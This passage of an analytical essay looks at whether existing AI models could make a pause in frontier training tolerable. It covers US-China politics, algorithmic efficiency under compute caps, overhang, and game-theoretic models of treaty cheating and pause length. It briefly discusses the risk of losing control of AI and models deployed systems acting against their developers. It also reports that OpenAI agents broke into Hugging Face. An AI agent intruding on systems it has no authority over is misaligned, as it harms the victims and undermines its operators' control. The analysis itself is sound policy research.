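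China's government has so far shown no interest in a slowdown. After Amodei published his September essay, Beijing described the American calls for one as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, so it is not surprising that Beijing saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

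Singer thinks the rejection reflects the state of relations between the two countries more than a settled position. He expects it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to push for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade.

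The harvest argument makes this problem worse. If models stop improving, countries gain mainly by running existing ones at scale, and the United States has seven to nine times as much computing power as China. A freeze that seems acceptable to Americans because they can still gain so much from existing models could look to China like an agreement to stay behind. The type of limit would also affect what China gave up. A low cap on training computation, like the one in MIRI's draft, would keep Chinese developers from matching the best American models, while a capability threshold would let them catch up.

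In an essay on what AI might look like in 2028, the American company Anthropic supports engaging with China on safety, and thinks this is most likely to succeed if the United States first tightens export controls and disrupts distillation. Those measures might give China more reason to negotiate, but they would also make it easier for Beijing to argue that the real aim is containment.

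## Algorithmic progress during a pause

Even if the United States and China agreed on a pause and every laboratory in both countries obeyed it, AI could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore allow better models each year.

### What a fixed cap allows

Effective compute is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of h each year, a cap of C operations will allow, after t years, what once needed

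C × h^t

operations. With h = 3, a cap of 10^26 operations allows after two years a model that would first have taken 9 × 10^26. To hold capability still, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

That works only while inspectors can find the computers. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who compared a pause to stopping electricity) warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better methods will eventually let people train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster would need nearly eight years to perform the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. After three years of progress, it could train an equally good model in about 15 weeks at h = 3, or three days at h = 10.

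### Estimates of h

The most direct way to estimate h is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measure how fast the computation needed fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this for many levels and averaged the results, using weights its author chose by judgement. Each trend line rests on a handful of models, so the method can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could read this as a 5^12-fold, or 244-million-fold, improvement per year.

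Other researchers fit an equation that links computation, capability and release date across many models. They usually assume, wrongly, that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that correcting this could make progress up to nine times slower in one of its author's own estimates. It still guesses that h is about 10, partly because most published estimates hardly cover post-training, where companies reveal little about the computation they use.

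*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived an estimate of 3.5 from the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates and gave most weight to the fall in the computation models need to answer graduate-level science questions, rather than the computation needed to train them.

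| | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2–200× |

The MIRI range is for its author's overall guess, which Epoch AI gives as 20×. The median across capability levels was 16×. Several well-known estimates cluster around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that they measure different things. For example, one concerns the cost of training and another the cost of running a finished model.

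The highest figures are for catching up with existing models, where distillation helps most. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. The best model has no stronger model to learn from. An h of 60 may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly more groups could copy today's frontier during a pause, but a figure nearer 3 is probably a better guide to how fast the frontier itself would move under a cap.

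### Whether progress needs large experiments

Even 3 may be too high, because researchers measured it while training runs were growing about fivefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that together they made training less than ten times more efficient.

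They estimate that most of the rest came from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They attribute 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, a decade of progress might amount to a 20-fold gain.

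If developers keep training larger transformers, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, even if nobody invents anything new. A cap on the size of training runs would stop that growth. It might also keep researchers from discovering the next change like the move from LSTMs to transformers. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, and a laboratory can't find that out without a large experiment.

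However, Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. They also didn't test improvements in data, which may be the bigger source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the models and datasets of 2019 with much later ones and attributed most of the gain to the data. Filtering web pages and writing better training tasks would be much easier to continue under a cap than testing new architectures at full scale.

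A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason, and Peter Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions. He suggests that governments could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work.

### Time horizons with less computing

Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much progress would slow with less computing. They use the time horizon defined by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

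In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of the methods and C the computation used in training. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computation spent on experiments, λ measures how much more computation helps, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Computing and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates over those years. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that if computing grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

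As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. Time horizons rose with computation much as the model predicts, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call this limited evidence.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which the company's computing grows more slowly after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If extra computing also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

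A pause would be much harsher than that slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and laboratories hold the computing they use for experiments at today's level. Efficiency then rises by the same *amount* each year instead of the same percentage. Starting from a rate of 3.5× a year, it would be 3.5 times today's level after two years and about 7 times after five, compared with 12 and 525 if the old trend continued. If a pause also cut experiments by 90 per cent, efficiency would rise by only about 70 per cent in five years. On this model, a cap on the final training run would leave the main source of progress unrestricted unless it also limited experiments.

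The forecast's weak point is its assumption that computing alone limits research. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving the growth of computing would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent. But Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out the possibility that AI does so much research that it can keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips.

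### Cheaper to run and cheaper to copy

Better methods raise the value of existing models by making inference cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chips also deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. If algorithms and chips kept improving at these rates during a pause, a job that costs $10 today would cost about 11 cents after three years. A hospital could then have a model check every patient's notes several times.

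But if training became cheaper at the same rate, a $1 billion run would cost about $11 million after three years. The number of organisations that could afford a forbidden run, and would therefore need watching, might grow from a few companies to hundreds of organisations during the pause.

Faster algorithmic progress also means that the world would forgo a larger factor of effective compute under a pause that stops AI from improving, but not under one that only limits hardware. Without a pause, if physical compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, training runs would reach 225 times today's effective compute after two years. (*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative tenfold a year, which would give 100.) With a fixed cap on physical compute, efficiency alone would give 9, so the world would forgo a factor of 25. If regulators kept lowering the cap to hold capability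 constant, it would forgo the full 225.

### Existing models as AI researchers

Models still in use during a pause can also do AI research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how models speed up work on their successors by writing code and preparing training tasks. In February, Scale AI, which supplies training data, reported that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. A pause on large training runs wouldn't stop any of this work, and cheaper inference would make more of it affordable.

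Tadepalli asks whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This would require fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip. If only work per chip improves, the tasks that still need people become weak links that limit progress, as in Jones's model of the economy, while if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work.

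A pause that really froze capability would freeze the share of tasks. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks, even unlimited free inference can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. With his central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do nine tenths. A pause that began before AI could do most research might therefore keep the speedup modest, while one that began a year or two later might hardly contain it.

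Under a cap that allowed better methods, the share of tasks would keep growing. Tadepalli's central estimates, drawn from past trends, put progress just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the threshold is 2. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, though Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not a probability. The result depends mostly on h, and no simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains accelerated.

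Tadepalli leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, while Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labour, so the truth probably lies between them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing would slow it substantially.

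This is a serious problem for the harvest argument, whose supporters want people to use existing models as widely as possible. A rule could forbid using the models for AI research but allow other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes something similar for pacing. Regulators would identify dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and if these crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications.

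Enforcement would be difficult. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Peter Barnett points out, but a few chips are enough to run it. A company that serves its model from its own data centres can at least look for customers who use it for AI research, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

### Chips waiting for the end of the pause

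A pause could also let potential progress build up, creating the compute overhang that a reader of *AI Summer Harvest* warned about. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang more broadly, as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if allowed to, especially by using more computing for training. The first training run after a pause could be far larger than any before it, leaving safety researchers little time to study intermediate models.

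*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, argues that people exaggerate the risk of an overhang. A pause would reduce demand for chips, research and skilled staff, so there would be less of each when it ended. Some of the remaining work has to happen in sequence and might take almost as long after a pause as before it. The essay also points out that if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause simply gives people more time.

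One reader replied that the first run after a three-year pause would be about 32,000 times larger in effective compute, with better chips giving 64 times as much computing per dollar, better methods another factor of 64, and larger budgets a factor of 8. Epoch AI's figure for chips gives only a factor of 3.3 over three years. With that figure and the same growth in budgets, the total is about 700 if methods improve threefold each year (h = 3). It is about 26,000 if they improve tenfold (h = 10), so the reader could still be right.

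In either case, the jump would be smaller than the growth the pause had prevented. Without the pause, if physical compute had grown fivefold a year, effective compute would have risen about 3,400-fold in three years with h = 3, and 125,000-fold with h = 10. An overhang is a problem because the increase might come all at once.

Another reader noted that demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing. This objection is much stronger now than it was in 2023. Epoch AI still puts growth in sales of AI computing power at 2.5-fold a year, and the harvest argument depends on firms finding ever more uses for those chips. The better existing models substitute for new ones, the more computing power will be available for training when the pause ends. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the cap in steps, although companies with idle training capacity would press them to raise it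 faster.

### A clock on agreements

Those chips would also make cheating easier during the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed training on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, a secret programme that started later would catch up faster. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between their models hadn't changed.

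Gan then asks when the follower would prefer to comply. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that nobody discovers in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover it in time, the countries go back to racing. At these values, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. When inspectors have less time to discover an advance, they have to work harder to keep the chance that high, and the added cost reduces the gains from cooperation.

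| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, cooperating is worth less to each country than racing, so neither would continue to cooperate. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit becomes 25.5 months.

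The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes faster growth in computing than Epoch AI reports for chip sales, which probably makes the dates too early. And the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's scenario the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts once it restarted. On the other hand, a 32 per cent chance of discovery means that a cheater would usually go undetected, and most governments would want a higher chance of catching one.

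Whatever the exact numbers, more computing power makes a secret advance faster. Better training methods would too, so legal research into efficiency would further shorten the time to respond. Governments could slow this loss of time by limiting the production of new chips, but that would leave fewer chips to run the existing models that are supposed to make the pause tolerable.

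## How long a pause could last

A pause will last for as long as the people able to end it think that another year is worth the price. If c(t) is the cost they feel in year t and b(t) is the benefit they see in it, the pause holds while

c(t) < b(t)

and is in trouble once c is larger. Both quantities are perceptions. A president may feel a fall in the stock market much more than a cure that arrives three years late, because nobody can say which patients the cure would have saved. If several governments have to keep a pause going, it lasts only as long as the least patient of them.

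### The cheap years

Unused value in existing models keeps c low at first. On the illustrative paths used earlier, existing models could yield 100 points a year. Suppose the people in charge value a year of extra safety at 20 points. They would end the pause after a little over two years if firms absorbed new capability at once, about three if each year's gain had to spread from 10 per cent use, and nearly seven if it had to spread from 1 per cent. If they valued the extra safety at 40 points, the pause would last only about a year longer in each case, because the forgone capability compounds.

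Existing models also run out of new users eventually. On the same curve, the yearly gain from wider use peaks at about 12 points in the fifth year and falls to 5 by the ninth. If American businesses keep adopting AI at the rate in the Census figures, half of them will use it by about the start of 2029. Most firms use it lightly, so existing models would keep adding value for a while after they ran out of new users.

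People may underestimate what they lose from a pause for a long time, because they can't miss a model they have never seen. If training had stopped at GPT-4, few people would have missed the coding agents that came later. That ignorance would help a worldwide pause last. But if one country kept training, everyone would see what its models could do, and people would suddenly feel the loss much more.

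Meanwhile, each extra year of pause probably brings less safety than the one before. Gan simulates pauses that a leading country and a follower both observe while they continue safety research, starting from a pessimistic estimate of the danger:

| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 points |
| 24 months | 7% | 20 points |
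| 36 months | 2.3% | 5 points |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 1 point |

The figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also removes the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent, because the second country completes its own, less careful development. With this favourable assumption, nearly all the benefit comes in the first two years, when c is also lowest. After that, b falls and c rises.

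### Months alone, years together

Most published estimates of duration are for measures milder than a worldwide pause. Amodei, for example, proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to build the next one. He suggested that legislation set the period at 60 to 90 days, and he committed Anthropic to trying 14 days.

| Measure | Source | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 weeks |
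| 60–90-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year |
| American slowdown without China | AI Futures Project | At most a year or so |
| International agreement | AI Futures Project | Years, potentially decades |

These figures come from the same group, so they don't confirm one another. They also measure slightly different things. Lifland's figures are median delays until AI fully automates AI research, while Larsen and Dean's figure is the delay until an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

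The short estimates result from partial restrictions and foreign competition, not from people running out of uses for existing models. The waiting periods and the cap gain little time because they only partly slow research, and stricter versions would gain more. An American slowdown could last only a year or so because China would then catch up. A country acting alone would therefore have to end its pause while the economic cost was still low, and more unused value in existing models would hardly change that. Unused value matters much more for an international pause, which could last long enough for the economic cost to become a serious problem.

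A year may also be too short to be much use. Larsen and Dean think the year in their proposal most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei is more hopeful about what an extra year or two could achieve.

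The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a five-year pause. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040. By comparison, cooperation lasts 18.9 months in the main example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*.

Gan's dates also depend heavily on the balance between the two countries. In the main example, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying the leader's methods and models. That help fades as the follower catches up, which gives the leader time to respond to cheating. If the share were 41 per cent, cooperation would fail after 2.5 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, cooperation would never start at the same monitoring cost. So if Chinese laboratories depend on distillation as little as the Zyphra writer believes, an agreement would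 be harder to sustain.

A very dangerous race does not necessarily make an agreement easier, either. When Gan uses the pessimistic risks from the simulations, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if the other side cheated, so the threat of restarting does not deter cheating. With a much lower starting risk of 25 per cent, cooperation is worth less and fails almost at once. Gan warns that these dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last, and the example's payoffs are too arbitrary to guide policy. Still, the results give reason to doubt that two countries would keep a five-year promise just because both gained from it at the start.

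### A pause in which every chip serves customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest rule, which lets companies use their chips only for outside customers, is the purest form of the harvest argument. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that a pause under such a rule improves safety much less than one that uses the chips for safety research.

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Many people would put the risk far lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

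The danger per month at any moment is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger from having the current best model in use, k is the danger from each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause reduces the speed to zero, which removes the danger from new steps but leaves h. A model already in use can still act against its developers' intentions, and every extra month gives it more chances to do so. Gan assumes that the two sources contribute equally at full speed.

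Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on how quickly the laboratory learns. It normally puts 50 per cent of its computing into capabilities research, 45 per cent into serving customers and 5 per cent into safety research, and a month at this allocation removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If every chip serves customers, learning continues at half speed, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated computing and can come, for example, from studying models in use. If the capabilities research chips move to safety, safety research has eleven times as many chips, but the laboratory learns only 2.16 times as fast as usual because the most useful experiments come first.

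The net benefit of a short pause, per month, is

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead if development continues, and w is the danger of standing still for a month. The table gives this benefit at the start of the period, in units where 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Use of chips during the pause | Speed of learning | Net benefit of a month at the start | Pausing stops helping after |
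|---|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Usual share for safety | 1 | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Research chips moved to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

At the start, the monthly chance of catastrophe during a pause, w, is only about 0.2 per cent and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a pause is worthwhile even if learning is slow. But AI speeds up its own development, so capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the end. By month 14.8, w has risen to about 4.5 per cent, and a month of learning at half speed reduces later risk by only about the same amount. A pause that begins after that point adds more danger than it removes, and a longer one is worse. Faster learning moves that point back by about two months.

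A permanent pause that began in the first month, with every chip serving customers, would carry a total risk of about 5 per cent, because the danger fades as the laboratory learns. A permanent pause that began at month 14.8 would carry a total risk of about 65 per cent, the same as the remaining risk without a pause. Existing models are therefore a good substitute for better ones only if the pause starts while the existing models are still fairly safe.

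How much a 12-month pause at the best possible start date lowers the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how the chips are used. Giving them all to customers lowers it by 12 percentage points, to about 63 per cent. Leaving the customers' share alone and moving the research chips to safety work lowers it by 55 points, to 20 per cent. In the second case, customers could keep using existing models, but they would not get the large increase in cheap inference that would come from giving them all the chips.

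Gan's comparison could underrate the all-customer pause, because safety researchers at universities and nonprofits are customers too, and cheap inference would let them run many more experiments. The half-speed figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much laboratories learn from models in use.

The model probably understates the danger during an all-customer pause, because it assumes that the danger h depends on how capable the best model is and not on how many copies are running. Such a pause could nearly quadruple the computing available to customers, and better harnesses would give each copy more tools and more freedom. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained when they did it, so stopping the next training run would not by itself have stopped them. If danger grows with use, wide adoption would make a pause less safe as well as less costly.

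The paper's title refers to two promises that a regulator might want to make. The first is a ceiling on the danger in any month. The second is a deadline that lets no milestone slip by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. Gan sets the ceiling at nearly 5 per cent a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger that much would take at least 17 months, even with every chip working on safety. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay, so it can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in Gan's central case.

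Gan shows that a policy can keep both promises, but it is hard on customers. The laboratory first uses all its chips for safety research, then develops at the usual pace with a small share of a chip stock that has grown much larger. In the strictest version, customers get nothing for 30 months. In the version with the smallest losses, which relies on the central case, the safety phase lasts 7.5 months and customers lose about half the value of the first two years' service. A hospital could not rely on an AI model for its notes under either version. The harvest argument assumes that a pause leaves existing models running, but some of the safest pauses would require switching them off for a while.

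### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Gan measures delay mainly as a risk of losing to a rival, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the people who die during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

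His first calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is what they would get if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now with never launching, so it says little about a pause of a few years. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people may do much better by waiting.

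In the simplest version with waiting, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, and g the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls exponentially, people maximise their expected years of life by launching when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

The table applies this to a starting risk of 50 per cent, with m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
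|---|---|---|
| 1% | Already low enough | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work moves at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, people needn't wait long, and if it is very slow, waiting gains them too little. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and most of the best delays he finds are under ten years.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. Researchers can study only weaker systems until they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress from then on. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some of them,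 it is worth speeding up AGI development.

That is almost the opposite of freezing AI at today's level. Gan allows for something similar but finds a smaller advantage in waiting. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the first month to month 9.2. The pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. In this model, starting a pause a little too early therefore loses far less of its benefit than starting too late.

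Existing AI could also strengthen the harvest argument under Bostrom's model. If it helped researchers find life-saving treatments, fewer people would die during a pause. With risk falling by 10 per cent a year, halving the death rate would lengthen the best wait in the calculation above from about 9 years to 15. Bostrom doubts that deaths would fall quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach people all over the world.

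The basic model probably overstates how many people would die during a short pause. It uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent of people a year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but for the next few years the model's rate is about three times the actual one. At the actual rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive now if it reduced the chance of human extinction by a little under one percentage point, even if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

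*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out people not yet born, whose interests could justify a much longer wait. In the forum version, Bostrom says an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom thinks older people generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

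### Who would defend a pause

Businesses that depend on existing models would disagree about a pause, and some would change their position as it went on. A company that sells contract-review software would have good reason to support the pause, because its main input would get cheaper and no new model could suddenly make its product unnecessary. Firms that had spent heavily on checks and workarounds for today's models would also prefer those models to stay the best available.

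Chipmakers would probably oppose a pause from the start. The frontier companies might tolerate it for a year or two, while customers' use of existing models was still growing. But competition between similar models would lower prices, and the companies would still have to make payments on their chip contracts. Each year of a pause would give them a stronger reason to want something new to sell.

AI companies would have many ways to press for an end to a pause. The AI Futures Project expects them to pressure any official who judges whether their AI is safe enough, and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist. It would be easier to catch a company breaking a simple rule about what its chips may do, since less depends on anyone's judgment. A pause that ends when an expert panel declares AI safe might therefore end sooner than its designers intended.

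The harvest argument counts wider use of existing models as a benefit, but some of that use consists of employers replacing people, which complicates the politics. Someone who loses a job to an existing model is unlikely to feel deprived of a better model. In terms of the stopping condition, job losses make a pause feel less burdensome and seem more beneficial. McCluskey likewise expects worried workers to resist attempts to weaken a pause.

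However, those workers might also demand limits on existing models if those models took their jobs. Such limits would remove much of the value that was supposed to make the pause tolerable. A pause could also eliminate jobs through cancelled data centres and a fall in the stock market, and the people affected would want it to end. So far, AI's direct effect on employment seems small, at least in firms' own reports, so it is hard to say which group would be larger.

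Pressure to end a pause would probably peak twice. Share prices would fall as soon as governments announced the pause, before it had produced any safety benefit. In McCluskey's model, the index has recovered more than a third of its fall after a year. A pause that survived that first year might then face fairly little pressure until adoption of existing models slowed and the forgone capability became harder to ignore.

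### Whether a pause would ever end

Some people who favour a pause in principle want to save it for later. According to *AI pause the case for ASAP*, they argue that the public will put up with only a limited amount of pausing, which would be wasted on models that aren't yet dangerous, and that better models would be more helpful for safety research. The post calls this reasoning very questionable.

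There are good reasons to doubt that an early pause leaves less patience for a later one. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down early makes a later slowdown easier, because it sets a precedent and teaches governments and companies how to do it. It also warns that a government that plans to wait for a particular milestone before slowing down may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until AI has passed more dangerous ones. But members of the group disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would be clearly good or only neutral to slightly good. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

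The opposite fear is that a pause would never end. Bostrom warns that governments might present it as a brief moratorium and keep extending it until it became a permanent ban. Investors would be slow to finance large training clusters again after governments had stopped them once, and researchers would have moved to other work. Officials would also have more to fear from permitting a disaster than from delaying a cure.

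Past moratoriums have varied widely in length. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban was still in force almost half a century later. The biologists could meet their own conditions by changing how they worked, while the power companies had to wait for a federal decision.

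A pause that required proof that superintelligence was safe could easily resemble the Californian ban, because nobody knows what such proof would look like. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* is more optimistic and predicts that people will want to resume training once they have real reason to trust AI.

Frontier training would be easier to restart after a pause that kept existing models in use than after a ban on AI. Chip factories would still have customers, engineers would still run large data centres, and the companies would still have revenue. Millions of users would also know what AI could do for them and could imagine what a better model might add. For a pause to be permanent, every country able to break it would have to keep feeling that it was worth what the country was giving up, even as that grew. That seems less likely than an early collapse, unless existing models did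 something alarming enough to keep people afraid.
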